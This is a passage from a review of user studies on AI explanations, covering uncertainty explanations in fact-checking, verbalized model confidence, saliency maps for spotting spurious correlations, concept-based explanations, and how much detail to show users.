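| Used correct verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Appropriate decisions | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Trust in the system (10–50) | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts (p = 0.164), how often they used wrong ones (p = 0.307), how confident they were in their decisions (p = 0.652) or how much they trusted the system. The row for appropriate decisions, calculated from the two rows above it, shows how often people used a correct verdict or declined a wrong one. The three groups are almost identical on this measure, which is the closest available to accuracy because participants never gave a verdict of their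 own.

The experiment could still have missed a useful effect. Based on the published statistics, explaining the uncertainty could have lowered the use of wrong verdicts by as much as 13 percentage points, or raised it by as much as 6, compared with giving no explanation.

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2026) introduced the method behind the uncertainty explanations, and its raters found these explanations more helpful and informative than those from a simpler method. As with the popular bar graphs for image labels, higher ratings did not mean that people's decisions improved.

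The certainty percentage affected how often people used the verdicts. They used 62.6% of those with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty (p < 0.001). Following the percentage could not help them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that half the verdicts at each certainty level were wrong. However, the study used only two claims for each combination of certainty and correctness, so differences between the claims could explain part of the effect.

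Warren and colleagues suggest that the documents protected people from being misled. Among participants given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one, so explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. People accepted the verdict 50% of the time when they said they had used the documents, and 64% of the time otherwise. But they may have turned to the documents because a verdict already looked doubtful. Every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much they helped.

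An earlier fact-checking study found that explanations can change people's confidence without making it a better guide to whether they are right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read a model's explanation were less confident than people who read retrieved passages, whether their judgments were right or wrong. With either kind of help, average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

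### When the wording is the only clue

Chat programs rarely display a percentage, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

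In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

AUC = P(a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
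|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained information that their explanations did not convey. Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap. People's estimates were further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' internal confidence was, and the estimates were mostly too high. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overestimation. To cover the full range of internal confidence, the researchers included many questions that were difficult for the models. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, so anyone who expected its usual performance would have overestimated it. The choice of questions matters less for the discrimination gap, which depends on how well people's estimates and the models' confidence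 distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's estimates were lowest for answers that began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their estimates but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

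The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the internal confidence. They set two confidence thresholds and kept only the trials in which low-confidence answers came with "not sure", middling ones with "somewhat sure" and high-confidence ones with "sure". Both gaps narrowed in these trials. This is a simulation from selected data, because nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. But the result is plausible, since people lowered their estimates when they read "not sure" and the models' low-confidence answers were more often wrong.

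On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. Matched wording improved their estimates but did not make these answers more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When participants overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. In ordinary use, a warning could still prompt someone to look the answer up.

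### Hedging on the right answers

Wording matched to a model's confidence can only be as good as the confidence signal. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI places it. The person can't see the AI's board, so if several pieces are pink, a message like "I placed the pink piece" may not reveal that the AI placed the wrong one.

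The 210 participants judged the AI's moves from the position of the person giving instructions. With the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell correct moves from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). When the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong moves, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

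That result shows what ideal hedging could achieve, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added the doubt to those. Another group saw the same expressions of doubt on the moves where the model was most uncertain. The model's uncertainty barely separated right moves from wrong ones (AUC of about 0.55), and these participants heeded the doubt but did not make better decisions.

Current models may also not express their uncertainty to users. The three models that Poelitz and colleagues tested often acted when they were most uncertain. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

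### Predicting the answer to a changed question

An explanation might also help someone predict what a model will do next. Researchers tested this for image classifiers by showing people new pictures, and they test it for language models by changing the question. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation of one answer lets a reader infer the model's answer to a changed question.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed two measures of how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to other inputs. Precision measures how often the answers a reader infers from the explanation match the model's actual answers. Generality measures how wide a range of other inputs the explanation lets the reader infer answers for. The reader makes no prediction when the explanation doesn't settle the answer.

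Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, except for sale items. A model is asked whether a customer can return a full-price coat after 20 days. It says yes and explains that the shop accepts returns within 30 days. A reader who relies on that explanation will predict that the model would also say yes for a sale coat. If the model says no because of the exception, its explanation was true but left out part of how it decides.

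High precision alone doesn't show that an explanation was useful. Someone who has read the shop's policy can work out the right answer and assume the model will give it too. Participants in the cat and horse experiment seem to have done something similar, predicting what they could see for themselves.

A newer test, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), has a baseline without explanations. It covers explanations that a model writes itself and explanations that put into words which parts of the input mattered most, the textual relative of a saliency map. The predictor makes two guesses:

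guess without explanation = P(x, y, x′)

guess with explanation = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original input, y the model's answer, e the explanation and x′ the input with the changed question. The gain in accuracy from the first guess to the second measures the explanation's usefulness.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* defines the test with a human reader as P. A language model can fill that role more cheaply, but it may guess correctly without using the explanation. Comparing its guesses with and without the explanation reduces this problem, but doesn't show that a person would gain as much from the same text.

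Another part of the quiz tournaments required people to make a more practical kind of prediction. An agent could answer before its teammates saw what it would say, and the team could lose points if the answer was wrong. Teams could mute an agent they didn't trust, so they had to predict how reliable it would be. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. Gor and colleagues estimate that these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although 73% of muting decisions came later than ideal.

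An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Players also got better at choosing between two agents that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later, although the topics also changed between rounds. Players saw both the agents' explanations and their results, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. But the importance of recent accuracy fits the earlier experiment on questions about pictures, in which feedback helped and explanations did not.

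## What separates the studies where saliency maps help from those where they do not

Saliency maps have most consistently helped people find out whether a model relied on something it should have ignored, and have rarely helped them classify pictures. This pattern comes from Müller's review of 68 user studies, which covers many of the saliency map experiments described so far. All 68 studies measured performance, such as accuracy or agreement with the AI, and the review leaves out ratings of trust.

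### What the percentages mean

In 47 of the studies, researchers compared saliency maps with a baseline without explanations. Of these, 26 (55.3%) reported a benefit, 33 (70.2%) a null effect and 14 (29.8%) a negative effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some studies reported more than one outcome. In the husky and wolf task, for example, only some kinds of map significantly improved people's predictions.

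The percentages show how many studies reported an outcome, not how large it was. A study in which maps raised accuracy by 20 points throughout counts the same as one in which they raised it by 2 points in a single condition. Studies with many conditions also have more chances to report every outcome. Suppose researchers compare six useless kinds of map with a baseline at the usual 5% significance level, without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant difference is

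1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance. In the rest, a "benefit" or "cost" may be due to chance, and a "null effect" may only mean that the sample was too small. Müller included studies regardless of quality to cover a wide range of conditions, and considers the percentages less informative than the conditions under which maps helped.

### Judging the model or judging the picture

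The user's task made the biggest difference. Müller distinguishes tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output or spotting a fault, from tasks about the image, such as naming a bird. Saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the AI. When people had to classify images, the few benefits mostly appeared in comparisons with random guessing or under particular conditions.

Two of the image tasks were exceptions. In two studies of teaching, people who received saliency maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test. Puri and colleagues (2019) found that one kind of map helped experienced chess players choose moves, while two others made them play worse by highlighting too few or too many positions.

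Müller proposes that saliency maps help when the task mostly requires knowing where to look. This also fits the contrast between the husky task, where the answer lay in the background, and the fox task, where both animals' ears looked alike. But Müller identified the factors from the studies' results instead of choosing them beforehand, so the explanation still needs testing on new experiments. The distinction between tasks about the AI and tasks about the image is also unclear. The review classifies accepting or rejecting an AI's label as a task about the AI, but deciding whether a piece of a picture matches a word as a task about the image, although Müller acknowledges that the two have the same structure.

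### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

In tasks that asked people about the AI, maps usually helped more when the AI was wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that people expect an AI to get a picture right if they find it easy themselves, and that maps can correct this assumption. The reconstructed results of the cat and horse experiment fit this account, since most of the extra correct predictions were for animals the network had missed.

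Müller found the reverse in tasks about images. In a study by Sayres and colleagues (2019), maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present, but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. But the contrast is less clear than Müller's review suggests. Part of the evidence for the image-task finding comes from the leaf task, in which people predicted a network's output, and the review itself classifies that as a task about the AI.

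The share of wrong outputs in a test can therefore determine whether maps appear to help. Suppose maps improve people's predictions by 10 points when the AI is wrong and worsen them by 5 when it is right. The average effect is then a gain of 2.5 points if half the outputs are wrong, but a loss of 3.5 points if only 10% are.

### Map type, expertise and the choice of comparison

The type of map mattered less than Müller expected. About half the studies reported that different explanation methods led to different results, but nearly four in five had varied the method, so there were far more chances to find an effect of method than of the other factors. The method did matter in some tasks. For example, Grad-CAM helped people report whether a network relied on an artefact in the data, while people with integrated gradients did no better than chance. Distorting the maps usually made little difference,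 as in the age-guessing trial.

Only one study in the review compared users with different levels of knowledge about the images. Famiglini and colleagues (2024) found that more experienced radiologists benefited from finely detailed maps of possible fractures. Less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary heatmap colours than with red and blue used to show whether a fracture was present.

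Saliency maps look more helpful when compared with a weak baseline, such as random guessing, than with other information about the model. Adding them to confidence scores helped in some studies but not in others. Cau and colleagues (2023) found that maps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones, whereas an accurate confidence score should do the opposite.

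### Finding a flaw in a model

Saliency maps are well suited to revealing a biased model because the model often relies on the wrong part of the image, such as the snow around a wolf, and viewers can recognise this without knowing exactly how the model uses that part.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier trained on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME maps for the same pictures and answered again.

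| | Before maps | After maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase in mentions of snow is unlikely to be due to chance. Only two students failed to mention snow after seeing the maps, and even if both had mentioned it before, the p-value would be below 0.003.

A bigger problem is that no control group looked at the pictures twice without maps. Twelve students had already suspected the snow when they first saw the pictures, and hearing the same question again may have prompted others to look harder. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier, so trust may have fallen because maps make people suspicious of any model.

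In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and two colleagues reported a better test, in which participants decided whether to recommend a model for sale. According to Müller, people with maps were less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a normal one, though they did not fully reject the biased one. Müller also reports that maps helped people evaluate models that relied on irrelevant features, but not models with other faults, such as training on wrong labels. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge the model by its labels. Müller's review credits this second result to a later paper, but it probably comes from the same experiment.

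### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

In practice, someone checking a model may not know what is wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers made faulty models by adding a signal, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training pictures of one class. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants about possible irrelevant signals.

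One group saw SmoothGrad maps. A second saw results from TCAV, a method recommended by Alqaraawi and colleagues that measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to a concept. A third saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table shows median ratings.

| | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
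|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. All three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop, but 3 is only the middle of the scale, so the same experiment can count as a benefit in Müller's review and as a failure for Adebayo and colleagues. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the model.

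A warning may not have been enough because the maps did not reliably distinguish faulty models from sound ones. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of pictures containing a tag with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. For dog pictures, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. A user who sees the tag highlighted would therefore struggle to tell whether the model is faulty. The difference was larger for hand X-rays, at 0.66 against 0.53. Maps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was the flaw.

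People who don't know about a flaw may also never see a map that reveals it, because a map can highlight a hospital tag only on an X-ray that has one. If 2% of the X-rays carry the tag and an engineer inspects 20 at random, the chance of seeing at least one tag is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The engineer must then notice the highlighted tag and realise that it matters, as the clinicians in the trial of biased models had to with highlighted bones.

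A follow-up, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a common score for how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown flaws and suggests that some may be effective.

The evidence is stronger for using saliency maps to check a specific suspicion than to find unsuspected faults. Maps can mislead even AI developers, who find them useful for testing their ideas. Müller reports that some developers stopped looking for other faults after finding an apparent problem in a few pictures.

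### Three kinds of map, but no group without them

Kares and colleagues gave graduates in information and communication technology another task about the AI, estimating how often a classifier is right. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three pictures with saliency maps and estimated the classifier's accuracy on that kind. They then said which of six more pictures it would classify correctly.

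| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical measures on which it was best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

People with Grad-CAM estimated accuracy significantly better than people with LIME or guided backpropagation. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group, but not significantly fewer than the guided backpropagation group. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction with the explanations. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best on both user reactions and abilities.

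The mathematical measures predicted usefulness poorly, as the faithfulness scores did in Colin and colleagues' experiments. On some measures, maps with worse scores helped people more. For example, people with Grad-CAM or LIME made better estimates when the maps were less stable under small changes to the picture, although designers usually want stability. These patterns are tentative because they rest on only 12 kinds of object.

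Kares and colleagues did not include a group without maps, so the experiment shows which kind of map worked best but not whether any of them helped. An average error of 18 points could be better or worse than the error people would have made with the pictures alone. Someone who knew the classifier's overall accuracy and gave that figure every time might have done as well.

### Explained advice and plain advice

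The choice of comparison also explains why researchers can say both that explanations improve decisions and that they make no difference. Two meta-analyses, which pool results from separate experiments, cover explanations of many kinds. They express the difference in decision accuracy between groups as a standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean with explained advice − mean in comparison group) / standard deviation between people

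*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from nine articles. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled results from 14, including some of the same ones. The table shows the differences with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Compared with people alone | Compared with AI advice alone |
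|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 points, as in the cat and horse experiment, people are about 5 or 6 points more accurate with explained advice than they are alone. They are about 1 point more accurate than people given the same advice without an explanation, and that difference could be zero. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

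Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Explanations improved on plain advice by 0.38 in high-risk studies but by only 0.07 in low-risk ones, which was not significant. The overall result (p = 0.074) misses the usual 5% threshold, and Haag concludes that there was no detectable effect, despite writing at one point that the result rejects the hypothesis of no effect.

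These averages are weak evidence about saliency maps in particular. Only two of the nine articles that Schemmer and colleagues pooled used images, and some of the "explanations" were confidence scores. Both analyses also cover making decisions, not finding flaws in a model. Their results agree with Müller's finding for image tasks but do not contradict the evidence that saliency maps help people detect bias.

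### Explanations based on concepts

Saliency maps show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, and concept-based explanations add what the model detected there. In every study Müller reviewed that combined the two, the combination beat ordinary maps. But researchers often run such comparisons to demonstrate their own new method, and the largest benefit of CRAFT, a concept-based method, did not reappear when another group tested it.

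Recent experiments have tested concept bottleneck models, which first predict which of several named features are present, then calculate the label from those predictions alone. In some versions, the user can correct a feature, such as "striped chest", and see whether the label changes.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models with 705 people in two experiments. Participants had to spot fraudulent emails in one and tell two species of sparrow apart in the other. Each participant classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. The table shows how many the participants got right.

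| | No AI | Label only | Label and concepts | Concepts the user could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In both experiments, people who saw the model's concepts were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only its label. But when the model misclassified an email, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047).

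Bogani and colleagues also report that sparrow accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049), when they excluded people who had never changed a concept. That removed 35% of the group, and the self-selected people who remained may have been more motivated. The researchers reply that the same exclusion produced no gain for emails. This makes motivation a less likely explanation, but the groups being compared are still no longer randomly assigned.

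A smaller study gives slightly more support to showing concepts, but not to letting people change them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play blackjack with a model's suggestions, in eight groups of about 13. Concept explanations improved the accuracy of their moves (p = 0.042) on a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence of improvement. A standard two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Letting people change the concepts brought no significant gain. In the same study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin conditions. Those who saw saliency maps as well as concepts were right 82% of the time, compared with 75% for those who saw only concepts. The difference was only four diagnoses out of 60 per group and was not significant.

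Concept explanations can also fail to expose a flaw. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 people rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each decision, the study showed them five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was apparently using the background, which had nothing to do with the danger.

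Participants rated the AI 55.0 out of 100 on average when the backgrounds were identical and 53.6 when they varied, a difference that was not significant. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones, even though an instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other pictures. The experiment measured ratings of the AI, not decision accuracy. Müller and Klausing suggest that a watermark in a small patch is easier to recognise as a flaw than a repeated background, which people must notice across several whole scenes.

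## How much to show the user

Each confidence score, saliency map or internal calculation shown to users gives them something more to check the model's output against, but it also takes time to read and can distract them from the case itself. Several experiments have varied how much information people saw and measured what they did with it.

### Confidence and reasoning behind the same advice

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) varied two kinds of information in one experiment. The 131 student participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain on the route. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation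 or pick the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the adviser had been right.

Transparency here means how much of the adviser's reasoning was on the screen. For half the missions, participants saw only how heavily the adviser weighted each factor. For the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of the values it had calculated. If the adviser had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so an attentive user could find the mistake. Sixty-seven of the participants also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew these meant 90% and 60%, and both figures were accurate.

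| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Seconds per correct decision | Workload (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, no confidence | 85% | 72% | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| High transparency, no confidence | 91% | 73% | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Low transparency, confidence shown | 87% | 72% | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| High transparency, confidence shown | 91% | 73% | 10.7 | 4.2 |

When the screen showed more of the adviser's reasoning, people accepted correct advice more often (p < 0.001), decided faster (p < 0.001), reported less workload (p = 0.002) and trusted the adviser more (p = 0.01). Their overall accuracy, calculated from the table, rose from about 82% to 86.5%. They had averaged 83% in 20 practice missions without the adviser, at about 14 seconds per mission, so the less transparent advice mainly saved them time.

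Transparency did not help people reject wrong advice. They still accepted 27% of the wrong recommendations, even though the graphs contained the error.

Showing confidence levels made no significant difference to any outcome. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for its effect on the rejection of wrong advice runs from roughly an 8-point loss to a 6-point gain, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Transparency did not help more when confidence levels were also shown. It raised acceptance of right advice by 6 points without them and by 4 points with them, and low confidence did not lead people to make better use of the graphs.

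Participants did respond to the confidence levels. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted fewer of its right ones (87% against 91%) and took longer to decide.

Tatasciore and colleagues compare this null result with the benefit that McGuirl and Sarter found for pilots. The pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. In a choice between two options, someone with no other information should reject advice only if it is more likely wrong than right. Pilots could therefore gain by rejecting low-confidence advice. The vehicle adviser was more likely right than wrong even at its lower confidence level, so its confidence could help only by showing people which missions to examine more closely, and they had enough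 time to examine every mission. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence levels may matter more to people who have other tasks to do at the same time.

### A clear model and a strange apartment

Seeing how a model works can also make people worse at correcting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used either two of the facts or all eight. Some participants could see the number by which the model multiplied each fact, while others saw the model as a black box.

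In the first experiment, 1,250 people worked either without a model or with one of these four versions. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The clear two-fact model was the easiest to predict (p < 0.001). On ordinary apartments, however, people followed it no more closely than the eight-fact black box (p = 0.5). They would have done better by accepting the model's prices.

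The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the inflated price less than people given the model as a black box (p = 0.003). The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price against which to measure errors. But on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with the clear model made larger errors than people with the black box (p < 0.001), and people with no model made the smallest errors. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which used prices closer to the US average.

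Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes. The first is overload, since people busy with the model's numbers may fail to notice that the apartment is odd. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. Someone who can reproduce the model's calculation works out the inflated price before giving an estimate, while someone with a black box tends to guess a lower price first and anchor on that.

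The last two experiments helped to separate these causes:

- **Own estimate first.** When 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they met the model, the clear model no longer made them worse at correcting the three-bathroom price (p = 0.847).
- **A warning.** In the final experiment, 800 people did not have to guess the model's prediction, which removed one source of anchoring. The clear model still reduced their corrections (p < 0.001). When a message told them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, the difference was no longer significant.

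These results fit the overload explanation, but the researchers inferred it from people's price estimates and did not measure attention. The message also named the exact problem, which would help people whatever their reason for missing it. For the odder of two apartments in the final experiment, some difference may have remained (p = 0.101). The results for the clear eight-fact model are better support. That version put the most information on the screen, and in the first two experiments the people who used it did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating ordinary prices.

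The benefit for prediction also depends on how simple the model is. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found in a study of 1,000 people that participants predicted a model's output less accurately when it took more operations to calculate.

The vehicle adviser's graphs helped people, but the apartment model's numbers did not. This may be because the graphs showed finished calculations for the current mission, whereas people had to apply the apartment model's general multipliers themselves. Transparency did not make people better at rejecting bad advice in either study.

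### Explanations on request

One way to avoid overload is to show the details only when users ask for them. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, developed this idea with the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. One version had only a gauge, while the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating, much like a saliency map for text.

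Before trying the program, 74 people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate than the gauge version (p = 0.022). After using both, 37 people preferred each one, and their trust in the two did not differ. Thirteen of those who preferred the gauge version found the colours distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

The simpler version also misled almost a quarter of the people who preferred it, who thought it assessed the writing as a whole. Both versions used the same model, which scored words one by one. The colours let people see mistakes that the gauge did not show. One participant could not accept that the program treated "isolated", the most negative word in the text, as unimportant.

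In a second study, 12 students used the E-meter while describing their thoughts aloud. Half saw coloured words as they typed, and half could reveal the colours with a button after they finished. Several wanted only the few most important words coloured. Others objected to correct colours, such as the slightly negative one for "I", which people use more when their mood is low. One student read the coloured text and then tried to press the button again to see more.

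Springer and Whittaker therefore propose explaining a program in stages. A user's first press of a button would show a sentence about how the program works, and the second would show the words that most influenced its output. Later presses would show the remaining details and the source of its data. They did not compare this design with one that shows everything at once, and they measured preferences and trust, not reliance or decision accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until users ask for them, and they too leave testing the idea to future work.

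A design that shows explanations only on request depends on users knowing when to ask. If they request an explanation for 30% of wrong outputs, and it reveals the error in half of those cases, they catch 15% of the errors this way. Users are least likely to question confident wrong answers, so a designer should measure how often they open the explanation when the output is wrong, not only how often they open it overall.

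### Puzzles and arguments

The best amount of information may also depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles and written logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

In the first of three studies, 27 people solved puzzles in stages. On their own, they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. But the explanation made them more confident (p = 0.010).

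The second study gave each of 100 people one of four kinds of AI support, or none, for ten puzzles. The AI was right on six. People without support averaged 24.6% correct, and the four groups with support averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. People who saw the AI's probability for every option corrected 37.5% of its wrong answers, while those who read explanations written by a language model corrected 16.2%. With 20 people per group, even this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.055 across all four groups).

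On the logic questions, 80 people had the following results. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

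People were significantly more accurate with the model's explanations than with any other support, and only those who read the explanations did better than the AI, which was 60% accurate. This is one of the clearest benefits of explanations in any of the experiments. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can easily compare a written argument with a written question, but have to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes.

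The evidence for a difference between the tasks is weaker than the evidence for either result alone. The two studies used different AI models, whose probabilities differed in quality. On the logic questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so it is not surprising that the probabilities helped people little. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, which is probably a copying error. A better test would use one model for both tasks, with probabilities equally well calibrated on each.

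### Rights, results and auditors

People who would show users everything have reasons besides better decisions. Someone refused a loan or parole may be owed the reasons even if reading them would not change the outcome. Similarly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that policymakers may want assurance that a model used in courts does not consider race. Openness also limits how far designers can make a system look better than it is. For example, users credited the E-meter's plain gauge with abilities it lacked. But a duty to give reasons does not settle where to give them, since a person can also receive them in a letter or a public document. A saliency map may not give the reasons at all if it marks a region without showing what about it mattered.

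Others would show users only information that improves decisions. A patient benefits more from a correct diagnosis than from the doctor seeing a heatmap, and the apartment experiments showed that detail meant to help can cause errors. This position has the advantage that experiments can test it, but their results apply only to the users, cases and outcomes tested. A display that helps on average may still hide a rare fault that the test cases did not include, and an hour-long experiment cannot show what people would learn over a year.

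A third position is to show auditors more than end users, because auditors have time to compare many outputs and alter the inputs. This fits the evidence that saliency maps work best for finding out whether a model relies on something it should ignore. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in effect acted as auditors. They could see from the model's numbers that it overvalued bathrooms, so they knew what kind of apartment it would get wrong. They then used that knowledge to give users a one-line warning.

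The objection is that users meet failures no auditor foresaw and have to take the audit on trust. In the apartment experiment, the researchers knew which cases needed a warning, but an automatic detector would miss some unusual cases and flag some ordinary ones. Users might then start to ignore its warnings, as drivers seemed to do with poorly matched alerts. Dividing information this way is therefore reasonable only if users receive the auditors' findings in a form they can act on and can get the details when they have reason to doubt an output.

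### What the EU AI Act requires

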